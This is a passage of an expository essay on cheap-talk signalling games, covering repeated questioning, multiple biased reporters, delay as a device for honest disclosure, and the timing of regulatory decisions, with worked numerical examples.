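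A maker whose product is repairable can't solve this problem by saying so. The claim passes Farrell's test, because types a and b would gain from both repairs and type c would lose. But it isn't durable, since the regulator would then ask which fault the product has. So the equilibrium in which she learns nothing meets both conditions, and the one with the useful report does not.

A promise never to ask "which fault?" is therefore worth 2/3 to her. Types a and b would each gain 1 from it and type c would lose nothing, so everyone could support a one-question rule before the talk begins. Keeping the promise is harder, because once she has heard "repairable", she would gain 1 by breaking it and the maker would gain 2. In other settings, a regulator needs to make the opposite promise, that she will carry out a check even if she would by then rather skip it.

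### A second question that brings out the whole truth

Baliga and Sjöström's other main example has four equally likely types. Decisions A to D each suit one type exactly. Decision E is a lenient compromise for types a, b and c. Decision F is even more lenient. The regulator finds it acceptable for types a and b but disastrous for types c and d, and type d prefers it to every other decision.

The July 2006 version of the paper gives the regulator a payoff of 5 whenever her decision matches the type, but the argument does not work with that number. The paper gives her best reply to "a, b or c" as E, worth 1 to her, but A, B or C would be worth 5/3. It gives her best reply to "a or b" as F, worth 2, but A or B would be worth 5/2. There would also be no credible objection to full honesty, so the second question would be unnecessary. The argument works with any payoff between 2 and 3, and the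 table uses 2.5.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 2, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Type b | 0, 0 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Type c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, −8 |
| Type d | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |

Two equilibria matter here. In the vague one, types a, b and c send the same message and get E, while type d identifies itself and gets D. The regulator expects (1 + 1 + 1 + 2.5)/4 = 1.375. In the honest one, every type names itself, and she gets 2.5. (Babbling fails even Farrell's original test, because type d can credibly say what it is.)

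With only one question, the vague equilibrium passes Farrell's test. The only decision that types a and b would prefer to E is F, and any claim that led to F would also attract type d. The honest equilibrium fails the test because a maker could say, "I am a, b or c, but I won't tell you which." The regulator would reply with E, which gives all three of those types 3 instead of 2 and gives type d nothing.

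The possibility of a second question reverses both verdicts. Suppose the regulator hears the vague message and is sure the type is a, b or c. If she lets the maker speak once more, types a and b will say "I am a or b", because F would give them 4 instead of 3. Type c doesn't want F, and the regulator has already ruled out type d, so she should believe the statement and choose F. The questions stop there, since neither a nor b would give up 4 to be identified and get 2. But if type d expects her to ask again, it will also send the vague message and then say "I am a or b" for a payoff of 8, so she can no longer believe the vague message.

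This also protects the honest equilibrium. The only credible objection to it was "a, b or c", which fails because the decision-maker would then ask for more detail. So each type names itself, and her expected payoff rises from 1.375 to 2.5. Because everyone knows she would ask the second question, she never has to.

In both games, a second question ruins the vague report because a type outside the group also makes that report to benefit from what comes next. In the four-type game, a maker that had to name one type would name its own, since it gets 2 from the decision meant for it and nothing from one meant for another type. Only the more attractive vague claim kept it from being honest. In the repair game, however, type c would lie if it had to be exact, so the regulator could get honest answers only by leaving the question vague.

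Baliga and Sjöström's examples suggest, without proving it in general, that a regulator can benefit from being unable to stop asking if the maker would answer truthfully when forced to be exact, and if further questions would break up the vague claims it is tempted to make. The applicant in the right-to-silence game meets the first condition but not the second, because she can keep refusing to answer forever. If exact answers would be false, pressing for them can destroy any honesty that vague answers had made possible.

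The maker on the 0-to-1 scale belongs with the repair game, because the maker would exaggerate any exact figure and the prospect of a follow-up leads makers of more dangerous products to say "above". However, the definition of durability doesn't formally cover this case, because it assumes a finite number of types.

### Disclosure in two stages

Baliga and Sjöström use a third example to show that the definition has its own flaw. The repair story fits this example too, with three equally likely types, but the maker of a type c product would now rather accept restricted sales than make any repair.

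| | A: first repair | B: second repair | C: restrict sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Type b | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Type c | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the maker says nothing and the regulator restricts sales, for a payoff of 2. The claim "fault a" is not credible, because type b would also prefer repair A to a restriction. Nor is "fault b", because type a would make that claim too. "Repairable" is credible, since the regulator would order repair B, which types a and b both prefer to a restriction and type c does not. But it isn't durable, because the regulator could then ask which fault it is, and type a would gain by telling her. By the definition so far, no durable claim can upset the silence.

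This is an odd reason to reject the claim, because the second answer only makes the first more worthwhile. After the second question, types a and b get 3 each, which is better for both than silence, and type c still does not want repairs.

Baliga and Sjöström therefore revise the test to depend on how the conversation ends. A claim is sequentially credible if the types it names can be divided into final groups that meet four conditions. Every named type is better off than before, none would rather be taken for a member of another group, no outsider wants any of the final decisions, and no further claim of the same kind could split a final group. In this example, the maker says "repairable" on the first day, the regulator waits, and the maker says which fault it is on the second day. Her expected payoff rises from 2 to (4 + 4 + 2)/3 = 10/3.

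A sufficiently elaborate statement can do all this in one day. *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1990) had proposed tests based on announcements, in which the speaker also explains what it would have said if it were another type. Here the maker would say, "The fault is a or b. I would tell you which in either case, and it is a." Saying only "it is a" fails, because type b would rather say that than stay silent. With the full announcement, type b does better by saying "it is b", which gets it 3 instead of 2. Baliga and Sjöström state that testing announcements for durability and testing claims made in stages always pick out the same equilibria. A careful speaker and listener could therefore achieve the same results without stages, but stages allow each statement to be much simpler.

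The useful report in the first repair game still fails the revised test. Type c prefers a single repair to restricted sales, so it would join in the first stage and name a fault in the second. A regulator deciding whether to invite disclosure in stages has to consider who else would like the decisions it leads to.

### Delay costs and the other assumptions

Baliga and Sjöström assume that waiting costs neither side anything. Both of their main results change if it does.

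In the first repair game, the answer to "which fault?" is worth 1 to the regulator. If another day's delay would lower her payoff by more than that, she won't ask, and type c has no reason to pose as repairable. She keeps her 11/3 without any delay. So an agency with a pressing deadline could do better than one with plenty of time, because the deadline keeps it from asking again, as a promise would. The same pressure would hurt the regulator in the four-type game. After the vague message, a second answer would raise her expected payoff from 1 to 13/6, so if a delay lowers her payoff by more than 7/6, she won't ask and the vague message is safe again. She then gets 1.375 instead of 2.5.

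Whether the delay hurts the maker matters just as much. Suppose that waiting for the second question lowers every maker's payoff in the first repair game by 2.5 and leaves the regulator's unchanged. Type c would get only 0.5 by posing as repairable, so it tells the truth and gets 1. Types a and b still prefer to answer both questions, which gives them 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The regulator learns the exact type and gets 13/3, more than she could have got if waiting did not hurt the makers or if she asked only once. This works for any loss from waiting between 2 and 3. If the loss is smaller, type c also poses as repairable, and if it is larger, types a and b would rather accept restricted sales. The makers of repairable products are worse off, because they get 1.5 instead of the 2 they got from the single vague report.

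The paper also assumes that the regulator's own request for more information doesn't change her beliefs. If she was sure the fault was a or b before she asked, she is still sure afterwards. This is reasonable if she asks on impulse, since she knows nothing about the product beyond what the maker has told her. It is less reasonable if something in her own tests prompted the question. She would then have evidence about the fault beyond the first report, and the maker might guess this from her question.

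Finally, she ignores contradictions. If the maker says "a or b" on Monday and "c" on Tuesday, one of the statements must be false, and she still believes Monday's. A real regulator would probably be more suspicious, but comparing the answers wouldn't help her in the repair game, because type c says "repairable" and then "fault a", which are consistent.

### The Stiglitz critique

Arguments of this kind face a more basic objection, which Cho and Kreps credited to Joseph Stiglitz in 1987. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) explains it with a model of education as a signal to employers. Workers are worth either 1 or 2 to a firm. Education adds nothing to their value, and a given amount costs a low-value worker twice as much as a high-value one. Suppose one worker in ten is low-value. If nobody gets an education, the firm pays everyone the average value, 1.9.

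This outcome fails a widely used test, Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion. Suppose a worker acquires a little education, which costs a low-value worker 0.15 and a high-value worker 0.075. Even at a wage of 2, a low-value worker would end up with 1.85, less than the original 1.9, but a high-value worker would end up with 1.925. The firm should therefore conclude that anyone with this education is a high-value worker and pay 2.

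Stiglitz objected that this reasoning stops too soon, because the test changes the firm's beliefs about educated workers but not about uneducated ones. If all the high-value workers get educated, the firm will pay only 1 to those who don't, and low-value workers will then get educated too, because 1.85 is better than 1. Education then no longer distinguishes the two types, so the wage returns to 1.9 and a high-value worker ends up with 1.825.

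Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a version of this critique applies to their own argument. In the four-type game, the regulator presses types a, b and c because she is sure that type d is not among them. If the makers foresee this, d will join them, and "I am a or b" no longer justifies F. Perhaps she can't break up the group by asking, so the vague equilibrium was reasonable after all.

They reply that theirs is a proof by contradiction. They assume that the vague message convinces the regulator that the type is a, b or c. She can then extract more, and anyone who accepts Farrell's reasoning for a single report has to accept this step. It leads to a contradiction, so the assumption must be wrong.

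The reply is logically sound, but it relies on the regulator believing an answer that no equilibrium contains. Unless the players randomise, she never chooses F in equilibrium, because type d would send any message that led to it. Zeng holds that a message should take its meaning from some complete equilibrium, and so compares whole equilibria. By that standard, the vague report beats the alternative in both main examples. In the four-type game, types a, b and c do better under the vague report than under full honesty, and type d does equally well. In the repair game, types a and b do better with "repairable" than with no information, and type c does equally well. Zeng's approach would therefore reverse both results. The regulator would keep her useful report in the repair game but lose full honesty in the four-type game.

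The disagreement is about what would happen if she did ask. The useful report in the repair game survives only if she expects a meaningless answer to "which fault is it?" when she and the maker would both gain from a true one. That is very close to the babbling that Farrell and Rabin called absurd, so the warning about the repair game seems hard to dismiss. The good news from the four-type game is a little less secure, because not every maker in the group wants the conversation to continue. Type c gets 3 if nobody answers her second question and only 2 once types a and b have answered it.

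## Several reporters and a decision that waits until they agree

Suppose that a rival company has also tested the product and knows exactly how safe it is. The maker still wants a decision b above the state, but the rival wants tighter restrictions, so its favourite decision is b below the state. If the two companies' reports differ, the regulator knows that at least one company is lying, but she can't tell which.

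### What two reports achieve without waiting

If both companies report at the same time and she must then decide, her difficulty is how to respond when the reports disagree. Her choice must leave whichever company lied, the maker or the rival, no better off than if it had told the truth.

She can do this when b = 1/10. Suppose the maker says 0.7 and the rival says 0.4. If only one of them is lying, either the state is 0.4 and the maker has exaggerated, or the state is 0.7 and the rival has understated it. Choosing 0.4 deters both lies. The maker gains nothing by exaggerating, and the rival, which wants 0.6 when the state is 0.7, ends up 0.2 away from what it wants instead of the 0.1 it would get by being honest. She can deter every other lie told by just one of them in a similar way, so she learns the exact state. From the maker alone, she would have learned only whether the state was above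 or below 0.3.

This fails at b = 0.3. Suppose the maker says 0.55 and the rival says 0.45. If the state is 0.45, the maker wants 0.75 and prefers every decision above 0.45 to the honest outcome. If the state is 0.55, the rival wants 0.25 and prefers every decision below 0.55. So every decision on the scale would reward at least one of the two possible lies. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, extend Marco Battaglini's condition for exactly when full honesty is possible. For opposite biases on the 0-to-1 scale, the sizes of the two biases must add up to no more than 1/2. If both companies wanted looser restrictions, the biases could be any size, because she could always believe the more cautious report.

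Full honesty can be easier to achieve when a question has several dimensions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that it is then generically possible however large the conflict. The receiver relies on each expert only where that expert's interests match her own. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst too much for the military, so the policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. If the two figures add up to more than the whole budget, she can give everything to healthcare, which neither analyst wants. When no such common punishment exists and the set of possible states is bounded, large biases prevent full honesty, as they do on a single scale.

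Further rounds of free talk sometimes help, because a disagreement can then end in a gamble that both experts dislike. They can't help when the biases are large. If each bias is above 1/2, the maker prefers every other decision to 0 when the state is 0, and the rival prefers every other decision to 1 when the state is 1. Suppose the maker talks as though the state were 1 while the rival talks as though it were 0. If their conversation could end in a decision other than 0, the maker gains by talking this way when the state is 0. If it is certain to end in 0, the rival gains by talking as though the state were 0 when it is 1.

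To deter small lies, she also has to make decisions far from what either expert reports. At b = 1/10, suppose the maker says 0.55 and the rival says 0.50. A decision between the two would be natural, but to deter both lies she has to choose 0.35 or less, or 0.70 or more. Ambrus and Takahashi doubt equilibria that depend on such jumps, because a tiny mistake by one expert would lead to a very bad decision. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to survive a broad class of beliefs about errors in what the experts observe. Under that requirement, reports come in intervals again, as they do with one expert, and full honesty is impossible even on a very long scale. The best experts are then those with small and opposite biases.

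### Doing nothing until the reports match

*Wait and See* (Eső and Fong, 2007) gives the regulator the additional option of waiting briefly and hearing both companies again. Everyone prefers a given decision sooner than later. Nobody can make binding promises, so the regulator can wait only if waiting benefits her at that moment.

In the equilibrium, both companies report the true state at every opportunity, whatever anyone has said before. The regulator waits until the two reports match, then acts immediately.

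Suppose the state is 0.5 and b = 0.3. The maker wants a decision of 0.8, so it considers saying 0.8. The rival says 0.5, and the regulator waits. The rival will keep saying 0.5 at every later opportunity, so the maker can get no decision other than 0.5. Its lie only delays that decision, which hurts the maker. The rival faces the same problem if it says 0.2. Both therefore tell the truth from the start, and the regulator acts immediately. This holds for biases of any size, because neither company can change the decision by lying.

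She doesn't have to commit to waiting either. After a mismatch, she expects both companies to tell the truth at the next opportunity, which is reasonable because both know the state and can therefore agree on it. Suppose that each unit of delay lowers everyone's payoff by 1, in the same units as the squared losses. If she decides without information, she loses 1/12 on average, so she prefers to wait if the next reports will arrive in less than 1/12 of a time unit.

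*Wait and See* (Eső and Fong 2008), the revised version of the paper, points out that letting her choose a decision and a date together, once and for all, would not be enough, because she would always choose today and the companies would know it. She waits only because she expects to know more later. She had no such reason to wait when she could question only the maker, who could keep repeating a lie, but here the rival's next report makes the lie pointless.

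The decision-maker doesn't need to know the companies' biases, but this can also be true when she decides without waiting. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2019) analyses a one-shot game and finds that, with a restricted set of policies, whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one that is robust to uncertainty about the biases.

The result can fail if there is a fixed deadline. On the last day the regulator has to choose something, so the companies are back in the one-shot game, and one of them may do better by keeping quiet until then. A deadline could help the regulator in the repair game by stopping her from asking too many questions, but here it can take away the response that keeps both companies honest. Eső and Fong note that their result still holds if the end comes at random and is unlikely at any given moment.

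If the reports nearly match, say at 0.50 and 0.55, the regulator might think the state is one or the other, choose 0.525 and not bother to wait. The 2008 version solves this by having the companies report in two steps. They first report only how far the state is above the bottom of its half of the scale, so 0.2 and 0.7 produce the same report. Once they agree on that, they report which half the state is in. After two first reports close to 0.2, the regulator still doesn't know whether the state is near 0.2 or near 0.7. Deciding then would give her a loss of about 0.0625, so she has a good reason to wait.

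### Reporters who can make mistakes

All of this assumes that the two companies know exactly the same thing. If each has run its own tests, honest reports will usually differ, and a regulator who waits for them to match could wait forever.

Eső and Fong first solve a special case. The state can be any number, and the regulator knows nothing about it beforehand. Each company's reading equals the state plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The maker's bias is b, the rival's is −b, and each unit of delay lowers everyone's payoff by 1. If both companies report honestly, the regulator's best decision is the average of their readings.

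Suppose for now that she can commit to a delay. The rule that makes both companies honest is:

delay = 2b × (maker's report − rival's report) if the maker's report is higher, and zero otherwise.

To see why, suppose the maker adds a small amount e to its reading, which raises the decision by e/2. On average an honest decision is b too low for the maker, so its squared loss falls by 2b × e/2, or b × e. But if its reading is above the rival's, the exaggeration lengthens the wait by 2b × e. The two companies' errors are equally large on average, so this happens with probability one half, and the expected loss from waiting is also b × e, which cancels the gain. A bigger lie has further effects, all of which hurt the liar. By the same arithmetic, a misreport of size e in either direction leaves the maker worse off by at least e²/4. The same holds for the rival, with the directions reversed.

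There is no delay when the maker's report is the lower one, because neither company could have caused that mismatch by lying in its own favour. When the maker's report is higher, the regulator can't tell lies from bad luck, so honest companies sometimes have to wait. The difference between two honest readings has a standard deviation of σ√2, and its positive part averages σ/√π. The expected delay is therefore

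2bσ/√π.

For b = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, this is about 0.11. It shrinks in proportion to σ, so with very accurate tests the regulator gets the truth almost at once.

A delay of 0.11 exceeds the expected loss of 0.083 from deciding blindly, so a regulator on the 0-to-1 scale would rather have decided blindly. The special case avoids this problem only because it assumes she starts out knowing nothing, which makes the expected loss from a blind decision infinite.

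### How babbling replaces a promise to wait

The rule has a flaw if the decision-maker cannot commit to it. Once she has heard two honest reports, she has nothing more to learn, so she would rather act than impose the delay. The companies would foresee this and lie.

Eső and Fong's solution is for the companies to keep her uninformed until the delay is over:

1. At the start, the two companies tell each other their readings in private, at the same moment.
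2. Each works out the delay from the rule above. Until the delay is over, both companies babble in public, making random statements.
3. After that, both announce the average of the two readings and keep repeating it.
4. The regulator acts as soon as the public statements match.

The decision-maker is willing to wait because she has nothing to act on. Neither company can end the delay early, because it can't match the other's random statements without knowing them in advance, and she treats anything said before the delay ends as babble. Nor can a company gain by refusing to share its reading, because the other would then babble forever.

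A private channel is risky because the companies could also use it to collude. They don't need one if both see a random number that the regulator doesn't. Suppose b = 0.5, the readings are 0.62 and 0.50, and the hidden number is 3.10. The companies add the hidden number to their readings and publicly report 3.72 and 3.60. The regulator can see that the readings differ by 0.12, so the delay is 0.12, but she learns nothing about the state because the hidden number could have been anything. After the delay, both companies reveal the 3.10 and she chooses 0.56.

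The 2008 version also has an example that needs no hidden number. The state and both readings are whole numbers from 10 to 99, and the readings always differ by less than 5. The companies start by announcing only the last digits. If these are 4 and 5, a company whose reading is 34 knows the other's must be 35. The regulator doesn't know whether the readings are in the thirties or the eighties, so she is willing to wait for the first digits.

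It is a little hard to imagine two hostile companies cooperating like this to withhold information from a regulator, even for her own eventual benefit. Eső and Fong suggest studying more realistic procedures. Their construction does show that reporting can be honest even when the regulator can't commit to waiting, provided that those who know the truth release it slowly enough.

### Who can outwait whom

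On a bounded scale, the regulator won't wait indefinitely. Eső and Fong compare two kinds of patience. Let Δ₀ be the longest delay she would accept in order to learn the state. For each company, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the longest delays it would accept to get its own favourite decision instead of hers. If

Δ₀ > max(Δ₁, Δ₂),

and the companies' readings are accurate enough, there is an equilibrium in which she learns the state almost exactly and almost at once. The companies impose a fixed delay on themselves whenever their readings differ. It has to be longer than Δ₁ and Δ₂, so that no lie is worth it, and shorter than Δ₀, so that she puts up with it. They also assume that a mismatch by itself tells her nothing about the state.

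With squared losses and a cost of 1 per unit of time, Δ₀ is the variance of her prior beliefs, which is 1/12 on the 0-to-1 scale, and each company's figure is b², so the condition holds for biases below about 0.289. This limit is only slightly higher than in the one-shot game without errors, where full honesty is possible with two opposite biases of up to 0.25. Ambrus and Lu (2014), in *Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders*, found that one-shot games with errors also have equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the errors shrink, if the set of states is large enough.

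Waiting has a bigger advantage when delay hurts the companies more than the regulator. If a unit of delay hurts each company four times as much as it hurts her, the limit doubles to about 0.577.

The more the decision-maker already knows, the less time she will wait to learn more. Suppose she is sure that the state lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The variance of her beliefs is then 0.0033, so she will wait at most 0.0033 time units to learn the exact state. A company with a bias of 0.1 would accept a delay of 0.01 to get its way, so it can outwait her. Without errors, immediate honesty is still an equilibrium if the next reports come quickly enough. But Eső and Fong concede that her threat to wait may not be believable when the truth is worth little to her and a patient company strongly dislikes the truth.

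The assumption that delay hurts everyone may be harder to satisfy in practice. If the product stays off the market while the regulator waits, the rival may welcome the delay and can prolong it by contradicting the maker. If the product is already on sale, the maker has the same reason to prolong the disagreement. Either way, one of the two companies is likely to benefit from the delay, and a company that prefers delay to the right decision has no reason to agree.

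Agreement can also mislead. Suppose the second reporter is another maker of the same product instead of a rival, and both companies want a decision 0.1 above the state. If the state is 0.5, both can report 0.6. The reports match, and the regulator acts on them. Equilibrium only rules out lies that one company tells alone, so it doesn't rule out this shared lie. If the companies have opposite biases on a single scale, no lie suits them both, because any decision that one prefers to the truthful one is worse for the other. Eső and Fong therefore advise a decision-maker who fears collusion to ask simple, one-dimensional questions of well-informed experts with opposite biases.

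Even then, honesty is only one possible outcome. Every equilibrium of the one-shot game, including babbling, remains an equilibrium when she can wait. In others, the companies agree to name only a broad range and she acts on that. Before they know the state, all three parties prefer the fully honest equilibrium to these vaguer ones, so it is natural to expect but not guaranteed. Eső and Fong also admit that nobody has fully described the equilibria with several senders. With three or more fully informed senders, she wouldn't need to wait, because a single liar could not hide the truth.

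The paper illustrates its argument with examples but does not test it. One example is a long patent dispute over BlackBerry phones, in which delay threatened both the phone maker's business and the patent holder's patents. The parties settled in 2006, on terms that commentators thought appropriate. This fits the idea that harmful delay brings opponents closer together, but the parties may have settled without telling a court the truth.

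### When there is only one sender

Without the rival, the regulator has nothing to compare with the maker's report. She can announce that she won't act until the maker tells the truth, but she has no way to tell whether a report is true.

Waiting can still work when there is hard evidence. Eső and Fong give an example in which the sender can prove the state but wants the decision furthest from the right one. Silence doesn't point to any particular state, so in a one-shot game the sender would not prove everything. But if the receiver can wait and expects the proof at any moment, the sender gains nothing by holding it back, and so provides it immediately.

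If the maker can't prove its claims, delay can make it honest, either as a costly signal that the maker chooses or as a penalty that the regulator has committed to impose.

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks studied the costly signal in 2000, in a version of the Crawford-Sobel model where the sender can "burn money", or visibly give up some of its own payoff. A given sacrifice lowers the sender's payoff by the same amount in every state. Suppose the maker burns money by holding back its own product, which lowers its payoff by 1 per unit of time. With b = 1/10, a maker that claims a state slightly higher than the truth, by e, gains 0.2e from the looser decision. The claim is credible if it also requires an extra wait of 0.2e, which cancels that gain. So a maker in state 0.5 waits 0.1 time units, the maker of the safest product waits 0.2, and the maker of the most dangerous one doesn't wait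 at all.

The regulator then learns the exact state, but the average wait is 0.1. This brings the maker's expected loss to 0.11, more than the 0.0933 under babbling. If waiting hurts the regulator as much as it hurts the maker, she loses 0.1 on average, which is more than if she had decided without a report. She does better than with the two-way report, which involves no wait, only if waiting hurts her less than about a third as much as it hurts the maker.

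Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, but confirmed that burned money can make full honesty possible. In his corrected version, the sender can also combine talk with sacrifice. At b = 1/10, makers below 0.3 would say only that they are below 0.3, while those above 0.3 would reveal their exact state by waiting. But the maker must be able to sacrifice enough. Kartik proved that as the largest possible sacrifice shrinks to zero, the outcomes approach those of ordinary cheap talk.

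The regulator could impose the same waits herself only if she had committed to them in advance. Once a maker has truthfully said 0.8, the regulator knows the state and has no reason to wait another 0.16 time units. Ettore Damiano, Li Hao and Wing Suen examined committed delay in a 2007 paper on a voting game, which Eső and Fong contrast with their own model. In the voting game, the voting rule enforces a costly delay whenever the players disagree, so nobody has to choose to wait.

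Unless she loses very little by waiting, though, a regulator who can commit does better with the binding rule that grants the maker's request up to a ceiling and requires no waiting. Committing to a delay is more useful if she can also use the time to gather her own evidence.

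## When the decision is when to act

Sometimes the only thing left to decide is the date. Everyone may accept that an old product will come off the market or that a new one will go on sale, but the maker knows better than the regulator when that should happen. Delay is then part of the decision, as well as a way to get a better report.

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, studied a receiver who chooses when to take a step she can't undo. The sender knows the relevant fact from the start and can speak to her at any time until she acts. They found that the direction of the sender's bias matters most. A sender that wants her to act late often tells her the whole truth, though later than she would like. If the sender wants her to act early, a long series of reports helps her no more than one report at the start.

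### What waiting is worth

When a decision is permanent, waiting can be valuable even if nobody is lying. Suppose a regulator can permanently approve a product today. The product is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or do harm of 8, so approving it now is worth 1 on average. In a year, results from another country will show which it does. If she waits, she will approve the product only if it is beneficial, but the delay will have reduced the benefit to 8. Waiting is therefore worth 4 on average. The difference of 3 is the option value of waiting.

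Waiting has this value because approval is permanent. If she could withdraw a harmful product after a year, when it had done harm of only 1, approving today would be worth (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, and she would not wait.

In Grenadier and colleagues' main model, the news is a public price that moves at random. One of their examples is an oil company deciding when to drill a well. The regional manager knows how much oil the well holds, and everyone can see the oil price. Even if the company knew the amount of oil, it would keep waiting after the oil became worth more than the cost of drilling, until it was worth β/(β − 1) times that cost. Here β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on how the price grows and fluctuates. With the values the paper uses for its graphs, the multiple is about 1.92.

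### A maker that wants to act late

The paper's appendix has a simpler example without a random price, which uses the squared losses of the Crawford-Sobel model. Let 0 stand for the start of a year and 1 for its end. An ageing product will become too dangerous to sell at some point in the year, with every date equally likely. The maker knows the date and wants to go on selling for another tenth of a year, or about five weeks. (The appendix uses a bias of 1/8.) The equilibrium works as follows:

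1. The maker says "wait" until its own favourite date and then says "withdraw it now". If the right date is 0.5, it speaks up at 0.6.
2. When the regulator hears this at 0.6, she works out that the right date was 0.5. She can't go back, and any further delay would make things worse, so she acts at once.
3. The maker gets exactly the date it wants, so it has no reason to lie.
4. If the maker is still saying "wait" at 0.9, the right date must lie between 0.8 and 1. Her best guess is then 0.9, which is today, so she withdraws the product without being told.

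Her expected loss is about 0.0087, compared with 0.0308 from the best single report at the start of the year. She would have the same loss under the best binding rule, which grants the maker's request up to a ceiling. Here she doesn't have to promise anything, because she learns the truth too late to use it against the maker.

A regulator who insisted on a full report on the first day would do worse. She would have the facts in time to act on them, so the maker would slant its answer and she would again get only the two-grade report. Letting the maker speak later also works with larger biases. She learns nothing from a single report once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, but a maker that can choose when to report still reveals something up to a bias of one half.

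### A maker that wants to act early

Now suppose the product is new, and its maker knows the best release date but wants it released a tenth of a year earlier. If the best date is 0.5, the maker would like to say "release it now" at 0.4. But the regulator would infer that the best date is 0.5 and wait until then, so exact reporting fails here, as it did in the one-report model.

She can still get the two-way report, here with its cut-off at 0.7, and release the product at 0.35 or 0.85. Her expected loss is the same as with a single report. (The paper's appendix has the one-report cut-offs the wrong way round for the two directions of bias, but this does not affect its argument.)

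The table shows her expected loss at a bias of 0.1.

| | Maker wants to act late | Maker wants to act early |
|---|---|---|
| One report at the start | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Reports at any time | 0.0087 | 0.0308 |
| Maker chooses the date | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Best binding rule | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |

Grenadier and colleagues consider only equilibria in which neither side acts at random. This excludes Krishna and Morgan's lottery, but at this level of bias the lottery would help the decision-maker very little.

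### The conditions in the full model

In the model with a random price X, the state θ is equally likely to be any number between a lowest value m and 1. Acting costs I. It gives the receiver θX − I and the sender θX − I + b, so a sender with a positive b wants to act early and one with a negative b wants to act late. Let c = β/(β − 1). If the receiver knew the state, she would act when the price first reached cI/θ, while the sender would choose c(I − b)/θ. The results depend on how the bias compares with a limit,

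K = I(1 − m)/(1 + m).

- **The sender wants to act late and its bias is smaller than K.** Some equilibrium gives the receiver as much as the best binding rule without payments. Every type above m(I − b)/(I + b) reveals itself when the price reaches the level it wants. If the price reaches c(I + b)/m, the receiver acts without waiting any longer.
- **The sender wants to act late and its bias is K or more.** Waiting for the truth would delay her too much, so she ignores the sender and acts on what she already believes.
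- **The sender wants to act early and its bias is smaller than K.** No equilibrium is as good for her as the best binding rule.
- **The sender wants to act early and its bias is K or more.** Even the best binding rule would ignore the sender.

For example, if m = 0.15, I = 1 and b = −0.25, all types above 0.25 reveal themselves. If m = 0 and the bias is smaller than I, every type does. The same pattern holds for a broad class of non-uniform distributions.

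For a sender that wants to act early, Grenadier and colleagues fully describe the possible reports only when m = 0, and only for equilibria that keep the same form as the conversation goes on. The types then fall into infinitely many groups, with cut-offs at ω, ω², ω³ and so on, and each group recommends acting at its own price. With I = 1, b = 0.1 and the values used for the paper's graphs, ω is about 0.52 in the best equilibrium. Types between 0.52 and 1 recommend acting when the price reaches about 2.5, and types between about 0.28 and 0.52 recommend acting when it reaches about 4.8. The same equilibrium exists when the sender can speak only once, at the start.

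Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko prove in the *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations* that these groups widen when the bias grows or the price becomes more volatile. In the example, doubling the bias lowers ω to about 0.39, and doubling the volatility lowers it to about 0.49. Volatility matters because it makes waiting more valuable to the receiver, which increases her disagreement with a sender who wants her to hurry. So a regulator with more to gain from delay will learn less from a maker pressing for an early release.

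### Who should choose the date

If the maker wants to act late, the regulator should keep the decision. Letting the maker choose would raise the regulator's loss from 0.0087 to 0.01, because she could no longer step in at 0.9. In the full model too, she never does better by giving the decision away. Grenadier and colleagues give the example of a plant manager who wants to delay closing his plant because he doesn't want to move.

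The opposite can be true of a product launch that a manager wants to bring forward. In the example, letting the maker choose the date lowers the regulator's loss from 0.0308 to 0.01. The release is five weeks too early for her, but the date fully reflects what the maker knows. In the full model, letting the maker choose is better for her than listening if the bias is small enough, and worse if it is large.

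She can do even better by choosing when to hand over the decision. If she keeps control until 0.1 and then lets the maker decide, makers whose best date is before 0.2 release at once, and the others release on their favourite date. Her loss falls to 0.0087. The larger the bias, the longer she should wait before handing over.

However, she must not be able to reverse the decision, or she will want to postpone the release as soon as the maker announces it. Committing to a fixed date would be easier, but it would leave her no better off than with no report.

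### If she can undo the step, pay, or learn from someone else

Grenadier and colleagues don't analyse steps that the receiver can undo, but their reasoning suggests some likely effects. Their result for a maker that wants to act late should mostly hold. By the time the maker says "withdraw it now", the right date has passed, and putting the product back on sale would make things worse. But if mistakes are easy to correct, the regulator may not wait so long for the maker to speak. When the maker wants to act early, the power to undo a release probably makes honesty harder, because if the maker's report showed that the release was premature, the regulator could suspend sales as well as postpone them.

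Payments have a limited effect. Grenadier and colleagues let the receiver promise a lump sum, payable when she acts, to a sender who wants late action. It is never optimal for her to pay enough to remove the conflict completely. With the parameter values used for the graphs and m = 0, she pays nothing unless the bias exceeds about 92 per cent of the cost of acting.

Suppose the decision-maker may at any moment receive news that reveals the state. A sender that wants her to act late then reports sooner, because she might act without its report anyway. She benefits from these earlier reports even when no news arrives, as well as from the news itself when it does. If the sender could report only once, her having other evidence could make its report less informative.

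### When the facts change from day to day

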